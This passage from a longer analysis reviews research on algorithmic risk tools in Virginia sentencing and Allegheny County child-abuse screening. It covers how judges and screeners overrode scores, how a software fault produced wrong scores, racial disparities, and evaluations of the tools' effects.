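This is probably part of the explanation, but a correlation between districts can't show how much it explains, because places that pay for treatment may also have judges and prosecutors who favour it. Not every diversion needs a treatment place, either. Among the lighter sentences that judges gave under the tool in 2006, 82% included supervised probation and 48% a shorter period of incarceration. The 2018 brief also notes that diversion was uncommon in many of the most populous counties, where one would expect more services. A shortage of programmes doesn't obviously explain why judges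 spared a 22-year-old more readily than a 47-year-old with the same score.

Virginia could raise compliance more easily by requiring judges to give a written reason when they don't divert a low-risk person. Six in ten judges surveyed thought this would lead to more diversions, but two-thirds opposed it, and several complained about the paperwork. Kentucky had such a requirement, but judges there could satisfy it with two words.

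### A low score as protection for the judge

Across all rape cases, incarceration fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter after Virginia introduced the sex offender tool, even though the tool could only raise the guidelines. The 2019 paper found that people just above the tool's first cutoff were 6 points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer. But the increases for people with high scores were smaller than the reductions for people with low scores, whose guidelines hadn't changed.

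Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, added people convicted of sexual assault to the analysis and found that their sentences did get longer. The difference from rape cases may come from the guidelines. For sexual assault, but not for rape, the new rules also raised the lower end of the suggested range, which made a lenient sentence more likely to count as a departure.

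Although the tool was designed to lengthen sentences for rape, it led judges to shorten some of them. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protects a judge from blame, much as Albright later argued about recommendations in Kentucky. If the man reoffends, the judge can point to the score as a second opinion. Several Virginia judges proposed this theory themselves in interviews. Stevenson and Doleac call it the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a man whose crimes featured in American political attack ads in the 1980s.

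The fear of a backlash is realistic. In 2016 a California judge, Aaron Persky, sentenced a Stanford student to six months in jail for sexual assault, and voters later removed Persky from office. But the evidence that scores relieve this fear is indirect. Judges may instead have learned from the tool that many of these defendants were less dangerous than they had assumed. Stevenson and Doleac doubt this, because the form shows only how a defendant ranks against others, not how likely he is to reoffend. Still, a judge who saw a row of empty boxes on the form could infer that the defendant was less dangerous than she had thought.

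An explanation based on protecting judges from criticism must also account for why the nonviolent tool, which openly recommended leniency, did not reduce incarceration. One possible reason is the share of people on each side of each tool's cutoff. If a good score makes leniency safer for the judge, a bad score makes it riskier, since newspapers can quote either one. In 2006, about 58% of people convicted of rape scored too low for any increase in their guidelines, so the score gave the judge some protection in most of these cases. When the nonviolent tool began, only about 36% of defendants scored below its cutoff. For the other 64%, the judge had a form in the file that advised against diversion.

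## Allegheny County: what screeners did when the score was wrong

When a Kentucky or Virginia judge overrode a recommendation, researchers could rarely tell whether the override was a mistake. In Allegheny County, a software fault caused the risk tool to show child abuse hotline staff thousands of wrong scores. Researchers later worked out the correct scores, which let them check whether staff departed from the tool more often when it was wrong.

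### From a phone call to a score

Staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report meets the state's definition of abuse. For the other 11,751 reports, most of which concerned neglect, staff had to decide whether to screen the family in (send the report for investigation) or screen it out. Before they had the tool, staff closed a quarter of the highest-risk reports and investigated almost half of the lowest-risk ones.

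After a call screener looks up the family in the county's records, the tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a court will order the child removed from home within two years if the county investigates. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The process usually takes 30 to 60 minutes.

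If a report scores 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the screen displays "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. A supervisor must approve any decision to close the report. Under rules the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in 2024, the default is to close a report if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. Staff can override that default without a supervisor's approval.

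Investigators never see the score. They also work in regional offices, away from the screeners, so they have little chance to hear about it.

The county has changed the tool several times. The first version, which staff used until November 2018, also predicted whether somebody would report the family again within two years, and it displayed the higher of the two predictions. A removal score of 18 or more brought a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which supervisors could override despite its name. The county chose that threshold to catch as many children at risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse as possible. The second version dropped the prediction of new reports and added the default for low scores.

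The tool was still in use in 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes it in the present tense on its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The most recent version is Version 3, which dates from July 2019, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

Removal is an imperfect measure of harm. It follows an investigation by the county, so a model that predicts removal partly predicts what the county will do. A child can also suffer serious harm and stay at home. The county replies that a judge decides on removal after hearing lawyers for all sides, and it has compared the scores with hospital records. Among children with the highest removal score, 0.65% had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest. The score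 is therefore related to real danger, but "wrong" in the studies below means only that the score differs from what the model would have produced with the right data, and even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child.

### A fault that hid families' records

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the tool miscalculated scores because its database queries, run while a screener was handling a call, sometimes returned zero for things that were in the family's records. A mother with three earlier reports could be counted as having none. The county's FAQ describes a mistake that may have contributed. Some of the code searched tables that staff fill in later in the process, while the new data was still in a temporary table. Some scores also differed because facts changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was.

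The researchers recalculated each score from the corrected data. Normally the displayed and corrected scores are the same, so when a screener recommends investigating a family with a score of 18, nobody can tell whether she is following the score or reacting to the same troubling history that produced it. The fault made the two scores differ, as these three invented families show.

| Family | Displayed score | Corrected score |
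|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 |
| B | 12 | 18 |
| C | 18 | 18 |

If staff follow only the displayed number, they will investigate A and B equally often and C more often. If they ignore the number and respond to the facts behind it, they will investigate B and C equally often and A less often. If they do some of both, B's rate will be between those of A and C.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied 11,802 reports for which staff were shown a score and had a choice. Their 2022 follow-up, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, covers 10,946 reports between August 2016 and December 2017 and gives a fuller count of the errors.

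| Displayed score | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Fewer than a quarter of the scores were exactly right, but most errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than 5 points. The flags were much less reliable. Over those 17 months, 1,958 (69%) of the 2,849 reports that should have had a "mandatory" flag, which made investigation the default, didn't get one.

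The fault lasted until February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). Screeners didn't know about it, but in an early survey cited in the county's FAQ, nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did.

### Scores that were too low

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated families like our invented family B about twice as often as families like A, although the displayed scores were the same, so they must have been using something besides the score.

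Among families who should have had a flag, the investigation rate was roughly the same whatever score screeners saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff decisions changed after the tool arrived in August 2016. They had investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a flag, and this rose to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. Most of those flags never appeared on the screen, so they can't explain the whole increase. Fogliato and colleagues note that many of these families still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general, which would mean it influenced decisions even when its score was wrong.

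One difficulty is that the fault did not affect families at random. The software could only lose records that existed, so families with a long history were presumably more exposed to it. Fogliato and colleagues found a sign of this when they compared families with the same corrected score. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. If staff had only corrected for the error, they would have treated the two groups alike. The higher odds suggest that the families whose displayed scores were too low were in more trouble than even the corrected score indicated.

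Investigators' findings also support this. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators hadn't seen the score, so it can't have swayed them. But they could have been reacting to the same family history as the screeners, so their agreement may not be fully independent. The evidence is strong that staff did not follow the score blindly, but it is harder to say how accurately they corrected it.

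Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova compared reports with the same displayed score and similar recorded details. Staff investigated families whose score was too low 12 percentage points more often than families whose score was correct, but they investigated families whose score was too high only 4 points less often. Staff may have been more afraid of missing a child in danger than of sending an unnecessary investigator. It may also be easier to notice that a score leaves out three earlier reports than to work out why a 14 should have been a 10.

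### When overriding needed a supervisor

Staff investigated 66% of the families with a displayed flag, but only 57% of those whose flag was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that staff could recognise a wrong flag. But there were only 41 wrong flags in the follow-up, so the margin of error on the 57% is about 15 points either way, and the difference could easily be chance.

Fogliato and colleagues instead compared these families with similar families who had no flag. Those with a wrong flag were more likely to be investigated, and after an investigation they were less likely to get services or have an earlier case reopened. Neither difference met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. One would expect this pattern if staff sometimes followed a flag despite available evidence that it was wrong, and the researchers describe it as a slight tendency toward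 automation bias.

The two comparisons are consistent with each other. Staff may have overridden wrong flags more often than right ones and still have investigated some families only because of a flag.

Interviews make the second part plausible. In 2022 research summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Before a flagged report could be closed, a supervisor had to approve the decision and justify it in writing.

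Even so, supervisors closed more than a third of flagged reports. The fault explains few of these overrides, because nearly all displayed flags were correct. According to the county's FAQ, another reason was that many of the children were older and what callers described didn't feel like abuse or neglect to staff. The model gave these children high scores because of their long history with child protection and other services.

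Suppose a school reports that a 15-year-old keeps fighting with her parents. A supervisor who overrides the high score may be right that nobody is abusing her, but she may still be in danger, as the score indicates. Using hospital records, the county found that such children do face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury, and concluded that they might need help from outside the child protection system. An override like this one doesn't correct a mistake in the score, because the supervisor is judging something different from what the tool measures, as with the young defendants in Virginia.

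### Experienced and newer screeners

The staff who caught the wrong scores in the first months had mostly learned the job without a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who started later would do as well, since they might never learn to read the records for themselves.

Cheng and Chouldechova analyzed 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019 and found that newer screeners' decisions were somewhat more closely tied to the score than experienced screeners' decisions. Of the 76 screeners, 11 had handled many reports both before and after the tool arrived, 16 were regular staff who joined later, and 49 were temporary. Among reports with otherwise similar recorded details, a score of 20 instead of 1 raised the chance of an investigation by about 15 percentage points when an experienced screener took the call and by about 21 points when a newer one did.

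Newer staff caught underestimated scores about as well as experienced staff did. Among reports without a flag, an underestimated score was associated with an increase in the investigation rate of about 14 percentage points for experienced and temporary screeners and 15 for newer regular staff. This is some evidence that an office can catch these errors without screeners who worked there before the tool, though none of the newer staff had used it for much more than three years.

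Reports handled by the experienced screeners led to investigations more often at every displayed score. These screeners may have been more cautious, or they may have had harder cases. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex calls to experienced staff.

### Black and white families with the same score

While the fault lasted, staff investigated reports about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children with the same displayed score. However, the software was more likely to overestimate white children's scores, so Black and white children with the same displayed score did not, on average, have the same corrected score. When Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the direction of the error, the gap almost disappeared.

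That can't be the full explanation, because the gap was still 5.5 points at the same score from February to December 2019, after the county had repaired the software. It fell to less than 1 point only when the researchers also accounted for other details, such as the allegation, the children's ages and whether the law required the caller to report.

If callers describe the same behaviour as more serious in a Black family, comparing reports with the same allegation will hide that difference. Cheng and Chouldechova acknowledge that they may have underestimated the effect of race. Fogliato and colleagues, who adjusted for fewer details, found that Black children were more likely to face an investigation at the same corrected score, both before and after the county adopted the tool.

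They found no clear sign, though, that staff responded to the score differently depending on race. This differs from what Albright found among Kentucky judges.

### What screeners knew that the model did not

The first version of the tool did not use the caller's allegation. Two families with identical records got the same score even if one caller reported a toddler alone in a flat and the other a messy kitchen. The county had left the allegation out so that the tool would estimate long-term risk and the screener would judge the immediate situation. It added the allegation to the second version because screeners asked for it and trusted the score more when it was included.

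Screeners could also look up the family's history. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the tool uses only information that screeners can see, though they may not have time to read it all or know how to weigh it. When the fault made the tool count three earlier reports as zero, the three reports were still on another screen. Many screeners had read the records before they ran the tool. In the county's survey, over 60% said they rarely or never searched again after a high score, often because they had searched earlier.

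Judges had less chance to catch such errors. A Kentucky judge who heard only a risk level could hardly tell that someone had added up the points wrong. Virginia judges could look at the worksheet, but their best-documented overrides came from leniency toward young defendants, not from spotting a miscalculated score.

Nobody has run the Allegheny comparison on the courts in Kentucky or Virginia. The closest evidence is Bushway, Owens and Piehl's research on miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland. As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise it, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high. Allegheny's hotline staff did roughly the reverse. People may be better at catching errors in the direction they already worry about, which would differ between judges and hotline staff.

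What the caller said can mislead screeners. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), the county's report on the tool's second version, explains that screeners had often relied heavily on the allegation because they had to decide quickly. In late 2017, when the hotline was short of staff and calls were increasing, they began sorting reports by how serious the allegation sounded before they ran the tool. Some reports in the "not serious" pile turned out to have high scores when screeners ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later. Managers hadn't reported the problem, and the county says it was lucky to notice. It brought in extra support and began to monitor how long each report waited for a score.

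The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because screeners had access to the correct records. Other errors would affect the screener's judgment as well as the score. The county acknowledges, for example, that the same person sometimes has two identification numbers. The score can then leave out everything filed under the second number, and a screener who searches under the first may miss it too.

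Even with good records, staff in another office might use a score differently. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing families. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool put too much weight on the past and didn't account for context, and they seldom changed their decision. Allegheny screeners raised similar objections and were often right that the tool had missed something, but a caseworker can raise the same objections to a correct score.

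## Allegheny County: effects on children and racial gaps, 2019 to 2026

Allegheny County's hotline staff often noticed when a score was too low, but that doesn't show whether the tool helped children. The county commissioned two evaluations from Stanford University researchers to find out. Other researchers have disagreed about whether the tool made the treatment of Black and white families more or less equal.

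### Accuracy and workload after the launch

The first evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018, excluding the four months in between. At that time the tool could score a family only if one of the children was already in the county's records, so it could not score many newborns whose parents had long histories.

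Nobody knows for certain which investigations were necessary, so the evaluators judged each decision by what happened next. They counted an investigation as accurate if the county then provided services, or if it did nothing and somebody reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision to close a report as accurate if no new report followed within 60 days. These measures are rough, since a new report doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

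The figures below adjust for changes in the mix of families.

| Measure | Before the tool | With the tool | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate investigations, all children | 43.7% | 46.6% | +2.9 |
| Accurate investigations, white children | 43.0% | 49.5% | +6.5 |
| Accurate investigations, Black children | 45.5% | 45.4% | −0.1 |
| Accurate closures | 84.7% | 83.5% | −1.2 |
| Share of children investigated | 48.8% | 45.7% | −3.1 |

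Only the first two changes are statistically significant. Together they mean that about 24 more children a month had an investigation that counted as accurate, and nearly all of these children were white.

It is unclear how much of this gain lasted. When the tool came into full use, the accuracy of investigations jumped about 10 points above its earlier trend, then fell by about half a point a month. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, accuracy was about 44% after 16 months, in March 2018, only slightly above the average of 43% before the tool. But accuracy had already been falling slowly before the launch and would have reached about 38% if that decline had continued, so more than half of the gain over the earlier trend remained.

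The workload result has the same problem. The share of children investigated was lower on average with the tool than before it, but that share had been falling by almost half a percentage point a month and stopped falling after the launch. The tool may therefore have led to more investigations than the county would have carried out without it.

The home-visit rules changed when the tool launched, which may also have affected these results. Staff previously had to arrange a home visit before closing a report if any child in the household was under 7. After the launch, the age limit was 4. The accuracy of closures fell most for children aged 4 to 6, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suspect the new age limit was why.

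### The later version of the tool

The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), covers the revised model. It compares children reported between October 2019 and October 2020 with the same pre-tool group as before. This comparison is much harder because more than three years separate the two periods, and the COVID-19 pandemic began in the middle of the second, closing schools and disrupting social services.

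The evaluators adjusted for the pandemic months. They also looked at reports that staff must by law investigate, whatever the score. If those reports changed in the same way as the rest, the tool is unlikely to be the cause of the change.

| Outcome after an investigation | Reports staff could have closed | Reports the law required them to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| County provides services | −8.0 points (a 20% fall) | −3.8 points (an 18% fall) |
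| Child removed from home within 180 days | −2.7 points (a 33% fall) | −1.5 points (a 33% fall) |

The falls were about twice as large in percentage points where staff used the tool, but nearly identical as a proportion of the starting level. Most of the fall in removals could therefore have come from something that affected the whole system, such as a change in how investigators or courts worked.

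The fall in services also matters because, in 2019, services after an investigation were the main sign that the investigation had been accurate. By that measure, the later version of the tool coincided with a clear decline in accuracy.

The better evidence in its favour comes from closed reports. Among these, the chance of another report within 180 days fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the chance of another report that led to services fell by 2.7 points, or 41%. There was no similar fall after legally required investigations. This suggests that staff were closing reports on safer families, though the pandemic may have affected the two groups differently. The share of reports investigated rose by only 2 points, because staff investigated more of the reports with the highest scores and fewer of the others.

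Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that the tool and the changes around it "modestly improved a range of outcomes". That seems fair if the improvement is attributed to the tool and those changes together.

### Two baselines for the racial gap

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared what Allegheny staff decided with what the tool would have decided alone, and found that the staff's decisions were less racially unequal. In July 2026 Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with the tool to decisions from before it existed, and found that the tool had made them less racially unequal. Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons.

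Both can be right. In a hypothetical county, staff receive 100 reports about Black children and 100 about white children. The tool gives a high score to 40 of the reports about Black children and 20 of those about white children.

| Who decides | Black: high score, others | White: high score, others | Total investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 28, 21 | 12, 26 | 49 Black, 38 white | 11 points |
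| Staff with the tool | 30, 15 | 15, 22 | 45 Black, 37 white | 8 points |
| The tool alone | 40, 0 | 20, 0 | 40 Black, 20 white | 20 points |

Before the tool, staff investigated 70% of high-scoring reports about Black children and 60% of those about white children. With the tool, they investigate 75% of both and close more of the lower-scoring reports. This has reduced the racial gap in overall investigation rates from 11 percentage points to 8. The gap would be 20 points if staff investigated every high-scoring report and nothing else.

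For a county deciding whether to adopt a tool, the useful comparison is with earlier decisions, because staff made those without the tool. The comparison with the tool alone matters to a county that already has one and wants staff to override it less. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this second comparison purely theoretical, because Allegheny County never meant the tool to decide by itself. But preventing overrides moves a county's decisions closer to the tool's, and in the invented county that would eventually widen the gap.

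### How much the gap in investigations changed

Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 reports, made between January 2010 and September 2019, that staff were free to close. They classed a report as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as white if it listed a white child and no Black children. Their simplest regression is:

Investigated = a + b × Black + c × After + d × (Black × After)

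"Black" is 1 for a Black report and 0 for a white one, and "After" is 1 once the tool was in use. The number b is the gap before the tool, c is the change for white reports, and c + d is the change for Black reports, so d is the change in the gap.

They estimated b at 10.9 points, c at −0.7 and d at −3.3. Investigations of white families hardly changed, while those of Black families fell by 4 points, so nearly all of the narrowing came from investigating fewer Black families. When the researchers also accounted for the tool's score, the allegation, the children's ages and who had called, the gap was 6.4 points beforehand and fell by 3.1, or 48%. (The county's 2024 summary of research quotes larger effects, which come from an earlier draft.)

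We can read d as the tool's effect only if the two investigation rates would have followed parallel trends without the tool. The county's own evaluation, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, gives some reason to doubt this. In the 19 months before the launch, the share of children investigated fell by 0.67 percentage points a month for Black children and 0.22 for white children, so the gap was already closing. After the launch, both rates levelled off. Someone who extended the earlier trends would conclude that the tool had stopped the gap from closing further.

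Rittenhouse and colleagues find no consistent trend going back to 2010, but they acknowledge that the gap was unusually small in the last full quarter before the launch. Their yearly estimates also show that the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly returned. A comparison that stopped at the end of 2016 would overstate the lasting effect, as early results did in Kentucky and Virginia.

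Reports with the highest scores provide better evidence about the tool's effect. Among those, the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65%, and stayed down. The tool made investigation the default for most of these reports, whereas a general trend in the county would not obviously affect them more than others.

Rittenhouse and colleagues give that default much of the credit. This is doubtful for the early years, when the software fault kept most of the flags that should have set the default from appearing on the screen. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports, which is hard to reconcile with the error counts by De-Arteaga and her co-authors. The fault doesn't distort how Rittenhouse's team grouped the reports, since they recalculated every score with the latest version of the model.

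The tool may also have made screeners' decisions more alike. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap separately for 29 screeners and found that it varied much less after the launch, with fewer screeners having very large gaps. But the 2019 evaluation found no significant change in consistency among the 11 busiest screeners. The group of 29 included anyone with at least 20 calls in each period, and with so few calls a gap of 20 points can easily be chance.

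### Children removed from home

Before the county introduced the tool, reports about Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to the child being removed from home within three months. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that this gap fell by 1.9 points in a simple before-and-after comparison.

If judges or investigators had become more even-handed around 2016 for some other reason, the same comparison would wrongly attribute their improvement to the tool. The researchers therefore added a control group of reports that staff must investigate by law. The county had deleted older records of these reports, so the comparison with the control group starts in 2015.

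| Type of report | Racial gap in removals before the tool | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide whether to investigate | 3.5 points | −1.8 points |
| The law requires an investigation | 2.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Difference between the changes | | −1.7 points |

The last row shows the tool's estimated effect, a 48% reduction in the original gap of 3.5 points. The reduction was concentrated among reports with the highest scores. The control group makes a countywide change in attitudes a less likely explanation, because such a change should have narrowed the gap in both kinds of report. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, so the range barely includes zero.

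The control group also involves different kinds of allegations. About 64% of its reports allege physical abuse and 18% sexual abuse, while the reports that staff can close mostly concern neglect. Parents' drug or alcohol use appears in 22% of the reports that staff can close and in less than 4% of the control group. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the opioid crisis mainly affected white communities. If it put more white children in danger during these years, the removal gap would have narrowed among neglect reports and hardly moved in the control group, even without a tool. The researchers adjust for whether a report mentions drugs, but not for how dangerous a typical drug case had become.

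Another reason to think 1.7 points is too high is that investigators never see the score, so the tool can change removals only by changing which families they visit. About 9% of the investigations that staff chose to open led to a removal within three months. If that rate applied to the families behind the 3.3-point change in the investigation gap, the removal gap would have changed by about 0.3 points.

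The effect could be larger if staff had stopped investigating safe white families and started investigating white families in serious trouble. Rittenhouse and colleagues think something like this happened. But in their unadjusted figures for these years, removals rose by only about half a point for white reports and fell by about 1.4 points for Black ones. So some of the narrowing probably came from something else, or the estimate is high by chance. A true effect of 0.3 points would be well within the margin of error.

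### Missed children and unnecessary investigations

A county could narrow the racial gap without helping children, by ignoring Black children in danger or by investigating white families for no reason. To check for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of apparent error. They called a closed report a false negative if a child in it was removed from home within the next six months. They called an investigation a false positive if no removal followed within six months or, by an alternative definition, if the investigator substantiated none of the allegations.

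The published rates appear to be shares of all reports that staff were free to close, which gives the following numbers per 1,000 such reports.

| Apparent error | White, before and after | Black, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child was later removed | 15, 12 | 30, 27 |
| Investigated, but no removal followed | 370, 356 | 428, 412 |
| Investigated, but nothing was substantiated | 217, 178 | 248, 202 |

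Every rate fell for both Black and white children, and the researchers conclude that the tool reduced disparities while improving welfare for both groups. The evidence is stronger for unnecessary investigations than for missed children.

Among reports that the law required staff to investigate, the share in which nothing was substantiated rose from 793 to 882 per 1,000 for white children and from 762 to 872 per 1,000 for Black children. A countywide trend would therefore have raised the number of apparently unnecessary investigations, but that number fell where staff had the tool. Part of the fall, particularly for Black families, comes from opening fewer investigations.

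The control group gives much less reason to think that staff got better at avoiding missed children. After the investigations that the law required, removals within six months fell by about 25% for white children and 20% for Black children. The number of missed children fell by 22% among white children and 11% among Black children. If the county was removing fewer children in general, fewer closed reports would be followed by a removal, even if staff were no better at choosing which reports to close. The control group can't show directly whether staff got better at this, because they never close the reports in that group.

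The fall in missed children occurred among high-scoring reports, where staff investigated more often, which supports the researchers' view. But a general decline would probably show up there too, because those reports account for many of the removals. The extra investigations also had a drawback, since more families with high-scoring reports went through an investigation that no removal followed. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these families may have benefited from services at home, which could even be why no removal was necessary. They can't tell from their data whether the children were safer.

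### What critics object to

Black residents make up 13.5% of the county's population, but half of the reports that staff can close involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon's child welfare agency dropped a similar risk tool over its possible effect on Black families, and that California abandoned plans for one partly for the same reason.

One objection to the tool is that its data may reflect bias in who gets reported. The model doesn't use race, but it does use earlier hotline reports and records from courts, the jail and other county services. If two mothers treat their children the same way, but one has a neighbour who calls the hotline every few months, that mother's family gets the higher score. If people are quicker to report Black families, the tool will overstate the danger to Black children, and comparing families with the same score won't show all of the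 unfairness.

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) describe a broader objection, which they trace to Eubanks (2018) and Keddell (2019), that predictive tools extend the surveillance of disadvantaged families and use technology to treat problems that have deeper causes. Closer agreement between scores and investigations would not answer this objection. Haim and Vaithianathan also report that a study of 121 counties by Eiermann (2024) found that predictive tools narrowed racial gaps but may have increased interventions in poorer families. The Allegheny research on race doesn't test for such an increase.

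Supporters reply that the alternative to the tool is a person looking at the same records. Before 2016, staff could already see a parent's jail record or earlier reports but had little guidance on how to use them, and they investigated Black families more often than white families with the same score. Removing the score would leave the records and the staff's biases in place. This is a good answer to critics who think decisions were fair before the tool, but a weaker one to those who want the hotline to stop using those records altogether.

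Critics can also object that removal is both the outcome the tool predicts and the measure of whether it worked. Baron and colleagues (2026), whom Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, found that calls about Black children in Michigan were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for up to 19% of that difference. If Allegheny's courts and investigators also treat families unequally, a model trained on their removals will reproduce some of that inequality in its scores.

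Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that removal decisions can be wrong or biased. They argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so comparing the years before and after its introduction is still informative. This is a reasonable argument for measuring change over time, but it doesn't show that the scores are fair.

They also tried to measure the gap without relying on the score, by comparing Black and white children who had the same chance of removal within six months if staff left them at home. Because of selective labels, they could only estimate a range. The gap was between about 9 and 10 points before the tool and between 6 and 7 with it. Even by the estimate of the tool's supporters, most of the unwarranted gap remained.

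Two of the three researchers behind the 2026 study, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county on other projects, and both disclose interests in a company that does data analytics consulting. The third, Rittenhouse, declares no such tie. These ties are a reason to examine the study's assumptions closely, and some of those assumptions look weak. However, the evidence that the racial gap narrowed doesn't depend on these researchers. In the Stanford evaluation's unadjusted figures, which count children instead of reports, the gap in investigations fell from 9.4 points to 7.4.

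### Evidence from two other places

Grimon and Mills (2022), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*, avoided many of these problems by running a trial in Colorado that gave child protection workers access to a risk score for randomly chosen reports. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced how many children went to hospital with injuries. This is more convincing evidence of a benefit to children than anything from Allegheny County, because doctors treat injuries whether or not the child protection agency decided well. Random assignment also rules out an opioid crisis or a new age limit as the explanation.

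The Colorado trial also narrowed racial gaps, but the change was greatest among low-risk children, while in Allegheny County it was greatest among high-risk children. The Colorado workers saw a score with no default attached. The results suggest that having the score let them concentrate on other important details of the allegation. If so, workers can benefit from the tool without following it closely. Only 4% of the children in the Colorado system were Black, so the results on race may not carry over to a county where half of the reports involve a Black child.

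Haim and Vaithianathan studied an unnamed county in the western United States, where small teams meet for an hour to discuss up to four reports. From December 2021, the leader of a morning team could see a score from 1 to 20 and a colour from green to red, but afternoon teams could not because of a technical limitation. The county told teams to treat the score as one more piece of information and recommended no particular action.

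They report that the score led teams to pursue fewer low-risk reports and to choose an informal assessment more often for those they did pursue. It had no clear effect on high-risk reports. Morning and afternoon teams may well have differed before the tool arrived, but the timestamps were too unreliable for the researchers to check, which makes the study less persuasive. After the launch, morning teams pursued 48% of their reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. These raw rates point in the opposite direction from the main finding, which therefore depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Vaithianathan's involvement means that this isn't a fully independent check on the Allegheny results.

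Even these small effects faded, although teams seem to have looked at the score more often over time. They may have learned what they could from it or stopped taking it seriously. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could respond by making investigation the default for high scores and requiring teams to explain any override. Allegheny County has a similar rule, and the fall in its racial gap lasted among the high-scoring reports the rule covers. A similar requirement in Kentucky didn't stop judges from gradually returning to cash bail.

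## Were the overrides mistakes? Measuring their quality

Requiring officials to explain their overrides, as Allegheny County does, improves decisions only if the overrides this discourages are mostly bad, which depends on why officials override.

### Four reasons for an override

Suppose a tool recommends releasing a man charged with assault, and the judge sets bail he can't pay. She may know something the tool doesn't take into account, such as a threat he made to the victim. She may accept the prediction but have another aim, such as showing the victim that the court takes the assault seriously. She may misjudge the risk because the photographs in the file are shocking. Or she may agree that he is low risk but want to avoid blame if he attacks somebody.

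These reasons should leave different traces in the data. In the table, misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest before trial.

| Why the judge overrides | Misconduct among the people she releases, compared with the tool releasing equally many | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| She knows something the tool doesn't | Lower | The people she treats differently turn out safer or riskier than their scores |
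| She has another aim | Usually higher | Her overrides follow a trait that matters to that aim, and she predicts risk well when asked |
| She misjudges the risk | Higher | Her overrides follow details that don't predict misconduct, and she predicts risk badly when asked |
| She wants to avoid blame | Usually higher | Her overrides change with elections or publicity, though the defendants are the same |

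Researchers can't use a compliance rate to distinguish these reasons. If four judges each overrode the tool for a different reason and a court raised all their compliance rates from 90% to 95%, it would lose useful corrections from one judge and prevent errors by another. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) explains that mistakes are hard to detect because researchers don't know what decision-makers want or what information they have.

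Compliance doesn't prove agreement either. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model officials who treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it. A judge like this might follow a high-risk rating that she believes is wrong.

### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

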